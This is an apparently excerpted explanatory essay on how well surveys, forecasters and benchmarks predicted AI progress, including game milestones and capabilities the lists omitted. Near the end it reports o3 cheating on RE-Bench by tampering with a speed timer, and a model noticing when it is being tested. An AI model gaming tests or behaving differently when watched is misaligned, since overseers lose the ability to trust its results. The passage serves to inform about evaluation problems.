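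The Forecasting Research Institute also compared people with two simple methods, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. Individual forecasters failed to beat either method. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy a great deal, but even the median did not beat the trend line. This is partly because many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Still, the result suggests that extending the trend in past scores is a good starting point for forecasting AI benchmarks.

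### The 2025 AI Digest survey

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest recruited 421 people, mainly through its newsletter and social media, to forecast the coming year. They were very different from the superforecasters of 2022. According to Epoch AI, which analyzed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, most had some professional or academic experience of AI, though usually no more than five years. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three-quarters gave at least a 10% chance that it would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

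Half of the survey was about five benchmarks. The starting scores below include those of OpenAI's o3 model, announced in December 2024, where it set a new record.

| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human experts' reference level) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real faults in Python software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
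| Cybench: tasks from professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer desktop | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics with checkable answers | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two forecasts were almost exactly right and a third was seven points too high. The forecasts were 13 points too low for computer use and 20 points too low for hacking. Based on respondents' comments, Epoch AI suspects that many relied on a feeling that Cybench, the hacking test, was hard and did not extrapolate from its past scores. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on it because they might attract unwelcome attention.

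The forecasts were much better than in 2022. Optimism about AI may have helped, but it can't be the whole explanation, because respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as well as those who expected it sooner. The task was also easier, because respondents were forecasting one year ahead instead of two or three and had already seen how quickly language models could go from low to high scores on a new test.

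The other half of the survey covered what AI would do outside the laboratory, and the forecasters were less accurate there. Although they were probably more bullish about AI than almost anyone, they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue of only $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting point of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion, but this explains only part of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and even tripling from the correct starting point gives $19.2 billion. Revenue grew 4.8-fold from that point.

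The forecasters overestimated public concern about technology, however. The median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

The questions on danger relied on the risk ratings that OpenAI gives its own models. Respondents thought it more likely than not that the ratings for cybersecurity and for acting autonomously would rise from low to medium, and both did. They gave only a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high, but it did too. Many had argued that a model would struggle to invent a new kind of threat. They paid less attention to the other way a model could reach "high", which was by giving useful help to someone with only basic training.

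A fourth question, on persuasion, never got an answer because OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025.

### The experts' panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys the same people repeatedly. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which published its first results in November 2025, surveys more than 300 computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people from AI companies, along with superforecasters and members of the public. This lets the institute track whether individuals change their minds, which AI Impacts could rarely do because it mostly drew new respondents for each round.

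Experts on the panel have already underestimated how quickly capabilities would advance. GPT-5.2 matched their five-year forecast for hard programming problems within months. The median expert also gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. In September 2026, less than a year after the panel published that forecast, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. According to the AGI Society, an internal OpenAI model produced the proof, and the company used GPT-6 Astra to formalize and verify it. An early success is compatible with a 60% chance over 15 years, so this doesn't refute the experts, but few of them can have expected it so soon.

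The panel also asks directly about the use of AI. For example, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. Such a question takes longer to resolve than one about a test score and requires a good survey of workers, but we would learn much more from the answer about how AI had changed people's lives.

### What makes a question easy to forecast

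Benchmarks became popular with forecasters because they provide a numerical score, a public record of earlier scores and usually an obvious answer on the closing date. Metaculus's general-AI questions instead rely on lists of unusual demonstrations, which makes them harder to resolve. Benchmark results can still be inaccurate or incomplete. Epoch AI first reported the 2025 OSWorld result as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%. The final RE-Bench figure comes from a model that attempted only five of the seven tasks, and stronger models that were not tested might have scored higher.

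The bigger problem is interpreting the scores. An AI system passed the human reference level on RE-Bench in 2025, as forecasters expected. But the benchmark's problems have clear goals and quick feedback, while a researcher at an AI company works in a very large codebase with several projects running at once. Epoch AI therefore warns against concluding that AI could do the researcher's job. A forecaster in early 2025 who knew every benchmark result for the coming year would still have had to guess how many companies would buy the models and what criminals might do with them.

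Revenue questions show that a forecast can be about the real world and still resolve cleanly. Revenue could have been extrapolated, but in early 2025 the data covered only a short period and were partly secret, so respondents had less evidence than they did for benchmarks. Epoch AI's remedy is to collect more data on the real effects of AI, which seems likely to work for revenue.

It is harder to see how forecasting from trends would work for harm. Nobody wants to observe the worst outcomes even once, so there is no trend to extend. Forecasters have to use a substitute, such as a company's rating of its own model, and the company can change the scale or drop it, as OpenAI did with persuasion. The rating also measures only what the company believes about its model, so the question can resolve "yes" without a real attack.

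AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives a small example of the difference between how AI does on tests and how it is used. It grades prominent public predictions, and by September 2026 it had settled five. The only success was the Olympiad gold medal. Three of the four failures were about work: that radiologists would be obsolete, that AI would write 90% of code, and that agents would join the workforce, each by a date that had passed. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are very weak evidence, and AI did later write most of the code at leading laboratories. But graders could settle the Olympiad prediction in an afternoon, while people can argue for years about whether an agent has joined the workforce.

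Forecasting has become much cheaper. Alexander writes that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on conventional questions, and that hiring a team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. A platform with a limited crowd could offer only a few questions of general interest, but an AI forecaster can answer thousands, including obscure ones about one industry or one kind of misuse, if someone thinks to ask them.

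## Milestones that proved irrelevant

Eight of the 32 tasks in the 2016 survey were games. By December 2026, whether a machine could win at poker or Angry Birds made almost no difference to AI's users, the economy or security. Some of these milestones proved irrelevant because no leading laboratory seriously attempted them. Researchers reached others, but little changed outside research. In a few cases, people stopped regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine had succeeded at it.

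The table grades the eight tasks. The median years come from the respondents who gave dates.

| Task | Median year | Late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | Met in 2019, on a fairly generous reading |
| Beat the best players at new levels of Angry Birds | 2020 | Not shown |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players half the time, from video of the screen | 2021 | Not met as worded |
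| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' practice | 2021 | Not shown |
| Beat the best Go players after only as many games as they have played | 2024–25 | Not shown |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2026 | Met in 2020, on the standard set of 57 |
| Play a random, unfamiliar game like a novice within ten minutes | 2026 | Met for turn-based puzzle games |
| Explain a machine's moves to a layman | 2026 | Met |

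### Why there were so many games

In March 2016, two months before the survey began, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Both wins brought the laboratories wide publicity because many people considered chess and Go the height of human intellect.

Games are also convenient because scoring is built in, the reigning champion provides a human standard, and a program can play millions of times without putting anyone at risk. *The 2017 AIBIRDS Competition* (Stephenson, Renz and colleagues, 2018) notes that video games present many of the same problems as the real world in a setting that researchers can control.

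Most of the work people later gave to AI, such as office work, lacks the features that made games easy to study. Answering email, for example, has no world champion to compare a program against, and a program can't practice on ten million emails and find out each time how well it did.

### Angry Birds

The respondents who gave probabilities thought AI had a 90% chance of mastering Angry Birds by 2026, their highest figure for any task. In the game, the player fires birds from a slingshot at structures of wood, ice and stone to kill the pigs inside. A child can learn it in a few minutes, but a program has to predict how each structure will collapse.

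Researchers have held a contest for programs that play Angry Birds since 2012. The Leader, an Australian newspaper, reported that 16 contestants had five weeks to build a program for the first one, in Sydney, and that a human won. Ten teams entered in 2017. Most of their programs chose between strategies written by hand, and two simulated shots before firing. One used deep reinforcement learning and did respectably on the practice levels but scored zero on the new ones, probably because it had only a few dozen levels to learn from. In a separate match against people, 44 of the 45 human players beat every program. The best person scored 178,290 points and the best program 73,540.

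Programs did not catch up with people in the following years. *Hi-Phy* (2021) reports that none had outperformed people in any of the annual matches, and *Phy-Q as a measure for physical reasoning intelligence* (2021) found that two former champion programs could pass only a fifth of the competition levels. *Angry AI Birds* (2022) quotes the contest's website as saying that no deep-learning program had reached the semi-finals.

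General-purpose models have also struggled. *DeepPHY* (Xu, Bu and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models by giving them screenshots of the game and asking for the angle and power of each shot. The best model cleared 14 of 34 levels, compared with 22 for a human player and 6 for random shots. Across the physical puzzles in the study, models could often describe what should happen but couldn't turn the description into an accurate action. These models were more than a year old by late 2026, and newer models might do much better.

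The contest attracted very little effort. The 2017 teams came from universities and research institutes, though one also involved the online retailer Zazzle. In 2018 a team of students took second place, according to the University of Bamberg's *BamBirds Flying High*. No leading laboratory seems to have made a serious attempt. Such a laboratory could have generated millions of practice levels, since the organizers also ran a contest for programs that design levels.

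Alexander counted Angry Birds as the one task that fell outside the experts' 90% range in 2023. But AI Impacts had asked what a leading lab could do, whether or not it chose to try, so nobody can tell whether the experts were wrong about Angry Birds.

### Go and Atari with little practice

Two other tasks limited how much a program could practice. According to AI Impacts' notes, Lee Sedol had played about 50,000 games of Go in his lifetime, and AlphaGo had played perhaps a hundred million against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, needed 4.9 million games to surpass the version that beat Lee. That was far fewer, but still nearly a hundred times Lee's total, which was the survey's limit.

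For Atari games, researchers adopted a standard test that allows about two hours of practice instead of the survey's 20 minutes. In 2021 a program called EfficientZero achieved a median score above the human level across the test's 26 games. The survey's question went unanswered because few people had a reason to test a program after exactly 20 minutes.

Learning from little experience matters, especially for robots, which can't practice a million times without wearing out. Go and Atari are poor tests of this ability because a program can generate more practice games by using more computing, so a laboratory that wants to win has no reason to limit the number of practice games.

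### StarCraft and poker

DeepMind put serious effort into StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build armies and fight over a map they can only partly see. Its program, AlphaStar, first learned by imitating human play in 971,000 recorded games. According to *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025), imitation alone made it better than 84% of human players.

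DeepMind then trained AlphaStar in a league. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) explains that the main agents played against themselves and everyone else in the league, while other agents, called exploiters, looked for their weaknesses. This was meant to stop the program from cycling between strategies, forgetting how to beat one as it learned to beat another. *AI and Wargaming* (2020) reports that each agent played the equivalent of up to 200 years over 14 days.

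In December 2018 AlphaStar beat two top StarCraft II players in test matches on a single map, though it used a different interface from theirs (*Learning to Play*, 2026). One of them won a live rematch the next month against a version that had to move its view around the map as people do. By late 2019 AlphaStar placed above 99.8% of ranked human players with each of the game's three races.

This still fell short of the survey's milestone, which required beating the best players from video of the screen. AlphaStar received data about its units through what *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023) calls the raw interface. *StarCraft II* (2017), a paper by researchers from DeepMind and the game's publisher, Blizzard, had described playing the best humans from pixels as the "real" challenge. DeepMind moved on without meeting that challenge. StarCraft remained useful for research, and *AlphaStar Unplugged*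 turned its recorded games into a test of learning from past data, but no important product came of it.

The poker program Pluribus, built by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, won a clearer victory. In 2019 it played 10,000 hands of six-player Texas hold 'em against professionals who had each won more than a million dollars, and it won by a margin the researchers considered decisive. Training it would have cost less than $150 on rented computers.

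All three of Alexander's judges accepted this as good enough to win the World Series of Poker, although every player started each hand with the same number of chips, whereas in a tournament the stacks become very unequal and the minimum bets keep rising. Brown and Sandholm kept their code private to avoid harming online poker, and professionals were already studying with other software, so the result had only a modest effect even on poker.

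The Atari milestone also went largely unnoticed outside the field. DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in 2020, but it needed tens of billions of frames of play to beat the last one.

### When winning stopped impressing people

In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence and wouldn't only play chess. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, could only play chess. People have since come to think less of Go as a milestone too. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) lists it among the tasks on which AI had achieved superhuman performance through "memorization-and-retrieval shortcuts".

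Go programs can play well in positions that nobody has seen before, which most games soon reach, but they have strange gaps. In 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a leading program by slowly encircling its stones, a trick that a strong human opponent would have spotted. Another program had found the weakness by playing against the leading one. Superhuman results against ordinary opponents evidently didn't require the kind of understanding people had assumed, and people had similar doubts about the Turing test after programs passed it.

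Explaining a machine's moves lost its significance for another reason. Alexander's judges credited ChatGPT with this task in 2022, and they had a good case, since the survey only required the explanation to feel "concise and complete to a layman". But a language model can write plausible reasons for a chess program's move without any information about the program's calculations. Researchers now want to know whether such an explanation is true, which the survey didn't require.

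### An unfamiliar game in ten minutes

One game task, playing a game the system has never seen, still measures something important about AI. The system has to work out the rules and the goal for itself, and people need the same skill when they start a new job.

ARC-AGI-3 is the best available test. It consists of 135 original turn-based games, in which a level might involve rotating a mechanism or avoiding a guard. Most of the games take people a few minutes. The best AI model scored 0.5% in March 2026, and GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% six months later.

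ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in another run with the same software, Astra needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The testers were members of the public, so Astra played at least as well as a novice. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, while the human testers cost about $13 a game before bonuses. By November, three companies had models scoring above 97%, according to ARC Prize.

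The survey's task was broader, because a randomly selected computer game might require fast reactions. Astra finished the three-dimensional puzzle game *Portal* in September, but took 24 hours (Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra AI model beats Valve's Portal game solo in 24 hours*). Most people need only a few hours.

Companies may also have trained their models on similar puzzles. The Decoder describes a private set of puzzle games on which Claude Opus 5, an earlier model, had improved far less than on ARC-AGI-3. Epoch AI expected models to beat many inexperienced people at their first attempt at a complicated card game, but found almost no improvement when the models played it repeatedly. Models have probably met the milestone for turn-based puzzles, which is a real advance in dealing with unfamiliar situations, but the test is much weaker evidence of their ability to learn over weeks.

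### What later systems owe to games

Andrej Karpathy called the field's focus on games a misstep. That is a fair criticism of OpenAI's Universe platform, but researchers also used games to develop methods that today's assistants depend on. The clearest example is work on Atari games that led to methods used to train ChatGPT.

Reinforcement learning needs a score, and a helpful answer doesn't come with one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind developed a substitute on Atari games and simulated robots. They hid the real score from the program, showed people pairs of short clips of its behavior and asked which was better. A second network learned to give each clip a rating, *r*, so that the chance of a person preferring clip 1 to clip 2 was

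*e*^*r*₁ / (*e*^*r*₁ + *e*^*r*₂).

Equal ratings give a 50% chance, which rises as clip 1's rating increases relative to the other clip's. The program then practiced to earn high ratings instead of points. Atari was ideal for this experiment because the researchers could look up the hidden score afterwards and check whether the program had learned to play well from the ratings.

In 2022 OpenAI used the same method for InstructGPT, with two written answers instead of two clips. It trained the model on the ratings with PPO, an algorithm its researchers had tested on Atari games in 2017 and also used for OpenAI Five. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in nearly the same way later that year.

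Research on Go contributed to later work in mathematics. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games, including Go, by searching through possible moves and using the results to improve its evaluation of positions and moves. AlphaProof, which DeepMind announced in 2024, applied this method to proofs, treating a statement still to be proved as a position, a step in the proof as a move, and a complete proof that a computer could check as a win. Together with a geometry program, AlphaProof came within one point of a gold medal at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad.

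Poker research influenced later AI partly through Noam Brown, who found that giving a poker program 20 seconds to compute during a hand improved its play as much as making it 100,000 times larger and training it for 100,000 times longer. He later joined OpenAI and worked on o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering.

The influence of game-playing systems on reasoning models is easy to exaggerate. The models that won gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad wrote their proofs in ordinary prose, without AlphaProof's formal search. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried an AlphaGo-style search for its reasoning model R1 but abandoned it, partly because text can continue in far more ways than a board game can. *ARC-AGI-3* traces o1 to experiments in which language models wrote out their reasoning, not to games. Learning by trial and error from a reliable score seems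 to have carried over from games to language models better than the search methods did.

Research on games was therefore worth doing, even though the game milestones were poor predictors of which capabilities would matter. Christiano's team needed a few Atari games that a program could learn reasonably well. Their work didn't depend on whether any program could beat professional testers at all 57, and watching for that result would not have helped anyone predict when ChatGPT would arrive.

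### Tasks chosen to test forecasters

Arguably, the survey's tasks were never meant to be important. Grace and colleagues wrote that the milestones expected within a decade would provide "ground-truth evidence about the reliability of individual experts". Games suit this purpose because they often have clear results.

This is a good reason to include some games, but it doesn't fully justify the list's coverage, because AI Impacts also said that many of the narrow tasks had "social implications", and wondered whether machine-made pop songs would end the era of superstar musicians. And forecasts can be tested only if somebody attempts the task. On the gradings above, four of the eight game tasks had been met by late 2026. The experts' ten-year probabilities add up to 3.85, close to the actual total, but their Brier score is 0.36, worse than answering 50% to everything. Angry Birds, which no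 major laboratory attempted, accounts for more than a quarter of the experts' total error. If it counts as feasible though untried, the score improves to 0.26.

Skill at forecasting games is also weak evidence of skill at forecasting anything else. The respondents who gave dates expected AI to manage all eight game tasks by 2026, which was too optimistic, but their dates for the two mathematics tasks were decades too late. Translation and writing simple Python programs were better tests of forecasting skill, because companies wanted both and somebody was bound to attempt them.

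## Important capabilities that the lists left out

The 2016 survey included a forecast of when AI would win the World Series of Poker, but none of when it would be able to maintain a program. Hardly anyone now uses AI to play poker, while millions of people use it to write and repair software.

The table covers nine capabilities that had large effects by December 2026. "Named" means a list included the capability itself, and "near" means it included something related or raised the subject without setting a test. The OpenAI column combines the lab's June goals with its July project list. Anyone can propose a question on Metaculus, so the platforms column covers only the two questions on general AI, the 2022 tournament, the AI Digest survey and the experts' panel.

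| Capability | 2009 survey and roadmap | Robotics lists | OpenAI, 2016 | 2016 survey | Later surveys | Platforms | Closest listed item |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One system that follows arbitrary instructions | Near | Absent | Named | Absent | Near (2023) | Near (2020) | OpenAI's agent for complex tasks described in words |
| Learning a task from examples in the prompt | Near | Absent | Absent | Near | Near | Absent | Recognizing an object after seeing one picture |
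| Software engineering by agents | Absent | Absent | Near | Near | Named (2023) | Named (2025) | Building a website that takes payments |
| Finding and exploiting security flaws | Absent | Absent | Named | Absent | Named (2019) | Named (2025) | Finding a serious flaw in widely used software |
| Help with biological weapons | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Near (2023) | Named (2025) | OpenAI's risk rating of its own models |
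| Realistic images, voices and video | Near | Absent | Near | Near | Near | Absent | Reading aloud like a voice actor |
| Companionship and persuasion | Near | Near | Absent | Absent | Near (2023) | Named (2025) | Brooks's conversational agent with long-term context |
| Doing AI research | Near | Absent | Absent | Named | Named | Named (2025) | Automating the job of AI researcher |
| Recognizing or gaming tests | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | None; the Knoxville roadmap guarded only against cheating by developers |

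Some of these marks are debatable, such as those that depend on linking Nobel-quality science to AI research, since the two are only loosely related. But the lists written before 2019 named only three of the nine capabilities: OpenAI's lists named two, and the 2016 survey named one. The other eight of the 11 "named" marks belong to later surveys and question sets, which often added a capability when it was only a year or two away.

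### Evidence that they mattered

People now use the same model for very different kinds of work. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) analyzes 207,000 research sessions to compare how scientists in different fields use Claude. Anthropic found in its January 2026 Economic Index report that Claude could do large parts of jobs as different as data entry and database design.

AI has also reduced the amount of human work that hacking takes. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 companies and government agencies. The agent did 80 to 90% of the work, and a few of the attempts succeeded.

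The evidence on biological weapons is less direct because nobody wants to test whether a chatbot can help someone make one. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on an April 2025 test of practical virology, which included questions such as why a laboratory procedure had gone wrong. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. Growing a dangerous virus also takes materials and manual skill, so the test doesn't show that a novice with a chatbot could do it. Still, a month later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections because it could not rule out that the model would give a novice real help.

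In June 2025 an impostor used AI to imitate the voice and writing style of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, in messages to three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. The survey's reading-aloud task required speech that could fool an expert listener, but an impostor usually has to fool only a busy person checking messages.

Forecasters paid little attention to AI companionship as it grew. The non-profit Common Sense Media found in 2025 that 72% of US teenagers had tried an AI companion and that about half used one regularly. Brooks's entry for a conversational agent with long-term context described much of the technology but did not mention that people would become attached to it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that 68% of experts surveyed in spring 2026 expected AI to make Americans worse at forming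 meaningful relationships. Two-thirds of the public and about half of the superforecasters agreed.

The ability to game tests is the only capability that every list missed, and it also makes the other milestones harder to judge. METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, reported in June 2025 that o3 had cheated in 39 of 128 attempts at the research problems in RE-Bench. In one attempt, it tampered with the timer that measured its program's speed. AI Digest's forecasters had chosen RE-Bench as one of their five benchmarks earlier that year. Some models also notice when they are being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, remarked that it was being tested in about 13% of the conversations in Anthropic's automated safety tests. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently in ordinary use.

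### Learning from the prompt

Until about 2020, developers usually taught a language model a new task by fine-tuning it on thousands of labeled examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) showed that OpenAI's GPT-3 could often perform a new task without fine-tuning, with no change to its weights. For translation, for instance, the prompt contained a series of English sentences with their French versions, followed by a new English sentence, and the model continued the text. A prompt typically included between 10 and 100 examples, as many as would fit.

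On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with many. The last figure matched or beat the best fine-tuned systems that also had to answer from memory. GPT-3 did poorly on some other tests, including some reading comprehension tests. But larger models generally gained more from examples than smaller ones, which suggested that the ability to use them would keep improving. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model was learning a new task or recognizing one it had seen in training.

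The distinction matters little to someone who pastes two old invoices into a chatbot and asks for a third in the same style. By 2025, learning from examples in the prompt was standard textbook material. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes using it for tasks ranging from correcting sentences to mathematical reasoning.

The 2016 survey came fairly close to anticipating this capability. In one of its tasks, a system sees a single labeled picture of a platypus and must then recognize platypuses in nature photographs. According to the task notes in AI Impacts' account of the survey, neural networks often needed hundreds of examples. Researchers clearly considered slow learning a weakness, but they had in mind a better image classifier rather than a system that could learn a different task in every conversation.

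### A sorting routine and a maintained program

Two of the 32 tasks in the 2016 survey concerned programming, and both involved sorting lists. One required a neural network to learn to sort. The other required AI to write Python code for simple algorithms such as quicksort, a method for sorting lists, given a definition of a sorted list and several examples of quicksort at work.

A person can write quicksort in about ten lines, but respondents did not think the task was easy for a machine. Those who gave probabilities put the chance that a machine could do it at 50% within ten years and 90% within fifty. Grace and colleagues' combined forecast reached 50% after 8.2 years, in 2024.

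Maintaining a program is different from writing a sorting routine, which has a complete specification and produces a result that a computer can check in a fraction of a second. Suppose an online shop sometimes refunds too much tax. The programmer has to reproduce the fault, find its cause among perhaps hundreds of thousands of lines that other people wrote, and work out what the shop's owner wants to happen, which is only partly written down. The repair must not break the checkout page, and the tax rules may change next month.

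Developers got from the first kind of task to the second by letting models run programs, read the error messages and try again. METR measures progress by how long a software task would take a human expert. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the best model in April 2026 had an 80% success rate on tasks of up to about 1.5 hours. On 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3.1 hours. The median expert had expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year.

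Ordinary programmers adopted these agents quickly. Anthropic reports that the share of projects with signs of work by coding agents more than doubled after late 2025 on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. Claude Code users averaged 20 hours a week with it. The estimated value of a typical task, based on what freelancers charge for similar work, rose by about 25% between October 2025 and April 2026.

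Once AI could do the Python task in 2021, the 2016 survey had no programming milestones left. The closest remaining item was the automation of AI researchers, which respondents expected generations later.

### When AI would do AI research

The survey did include AI research, which was a strength. Respondents estimated when machines could do each of four jobs better and more cheaply than people. The table gives median answers from AI Impacts.

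| Occupation | Year for even odds | Chance within 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Truck driver | 2026 | 75% |
| Retail salesperson | 2029–30 | 60% |
| Surgeon | 2046 | 20% |
| AI researcher | 2066 | 1% |

Respondents who were asked for years and those who were asked for probabilities again gave different forecasts. When Grace and colleagues combined the two groups, the expected wait for automated AI researchers was even longer: 80 years among respondents who had studied in Europe, 109 among those who had studied in Asia and 124 among those who had studied in North America. The same survey put high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which would include AI research, at about 2061, another example of the gap between forecasts for tasks and forecasts for occupations.

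Laboratories' accounts from 2026 describe a job changing much faster. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its products by May, up from a few percent in February 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) calculates that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked.

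Code is only part of research, so Anthropic also tried to measure the rest. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* explains that Anthropic wants the public to see how far AI is building its own successors. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal records in July 2026. Claude then worked out how people and AI had done each type of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded how automated it was.

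By August, Claude "led" about 26% of the work, up from below 1% in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work, but none of it was done without people.

These are Anthropic's figures about its own product, and Claude did the grading. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to make Claude look capable. But it also published a much less flattering estimate. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company thought AI had made its research significantly faster in August but not yet twice as fast.

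Eight times the code and less than twice the research can both be true. Suppose coding took up a fraction *f* of the work and AI made it eight times as fast, while everything else took as long as before. Research as a whole would speed up by a factor of

1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/8).

This stays below 2 as long as *f* is less than about 57%. In practice the comparison is looser, because not all of the extra code is useful and people have to check it. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Automated monitors do some of the checking. According to IT之家, they flag about 100,000 conversations a week, and about 50 of those reach a human reviewer.

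The 2016 forecast gave a 1% chance of AI replacing AI researchers by 2036. It hasn't failed yet, since no laboratory can run without them, but 1% now looks much too low. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark puts the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 above 60%. Clark's milestone is narrower than replacing every AI researcher, and he works for a company that is trying to reach it.

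Other forecasters have been more cautious about the consequences. In a 2025 pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters how likely it was that, before 2029, AI would make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018. The experts gave a median probability of 20% and the superforecasters 8%. When they assumed that AI could outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the two groups nearly agreed, at 20.5% and 18%.

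A milestone for partial automation of research would have been useful in 2016. The survey asked only when machines would replace the researcher entirely, so its answers don't measure partial progress, such as a year in which AI went from leading almost none of the work to leading a quarter of it.

### Why the lists had these gaps

A general-purpose tool is hard to include in a list of specific tasks. Brown and colleagues mention correcting grammar, inventing examples of an abstract concept and criticizing a short story as things people might want from a language model. No survey would ask about any of these, but there are thousands more, and their combined value depends on how little effort each new task takes. A survey could have addressed this by asking when one system would complete most of a set of office tasks that its developers had never seen, using only written instructions.

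The lists also set high standards of quality and rarely mentioned cost. In the 2016 survey, AI had to match the best Putnam entrants, a team of expert translators or a professional voice actor. High standards make a milestone impressive and easier to judge, but much of AI's early value came from work that was only adequate and almost free, such as a first draft or a rough summary. The translation task that required only the skill of an untrained bilingual person turned out to be among the survey's most useful entries.

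Low cost matters just as much to criminals. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, explain that a fraudster gets better results by researching each victim than by sending everybody the same email, but researching a million people would take too much labor. AI removes most of that labor, even if its messages are no better than a human fraudster's. A milestone based on matching the best con artist would not capture this change.

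The 2016 survey also asked about each ability separately, so respondents did not have to consider what would happen if one method improved many tasks together. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten tasks a 30% chance. If the tasks are independent, the chance that AI achieves at least eight of them is about 0.16%. If all ten depend on the same breakthrough, it is 30%. The individual forecasts are the same in both cases, as is the expected number of successes (three), so only a question about the whole group could have shown which case the experts had in mind.

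Most authors did not see misuse as part of their task. Robotics researchers wanted funding, and the AGI community wanted to measure progress towards a mind. The 2016 survey asked about danger, but in separate questions about AI's long-run effects on humanity, to which the median respondent gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. In 2023 respondents rated their concern about fake videos, manipulation of public opinion and engineered viruses. These questions show that the researchers took misuse seriously, but they produced no date or test that anyone could check.

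### What people had already foreseen

Others had foreseen much of this. Brundage and colleagues began their report at a workshop in Oxford in February 2017, eight months after the survey closed, and limited it to technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. They describe 19 kinds of attack, including AI that finds flaws in software and writes code to exploit them, chatbots that win a victim's trust through long conversations, and realistic videos of politicians saying things they never said. They also suggest that a chatbot might eventually pose as somebody else in a video call. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants were fake.

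The report's 26 authors included Allan Dafoe and Owain Evans, who had also worked on the 2016 survey, and the report cites that survey. So people writing milestones had access to this knowledge. They also had a ready-made test in the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, held by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which programs attacked one another's systems while defending their own. Brundage and colleagues note that the winner then did badly against human experts. "When will such a program beat the best human team?" would have been as clear a question as the one about StarCraft, and Dafoe's team asked almost the same question in 2019.

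Brundage and colleagues could include many scenarios at little risk because they didn't have to commit to dates, and they say that the scenarios are not definitive forecasts and that some may prove impossible. They were also partly wrong about the method, expecting attackers to use reinforcement learning, and neural networks that would guide a search for bugs much as AlphaGo searched for moves. The agents that later broke into companies were language models trained to write code. But a milestone describes a result, so a survey could have included the idea without anyone knowing how it would be achieved.

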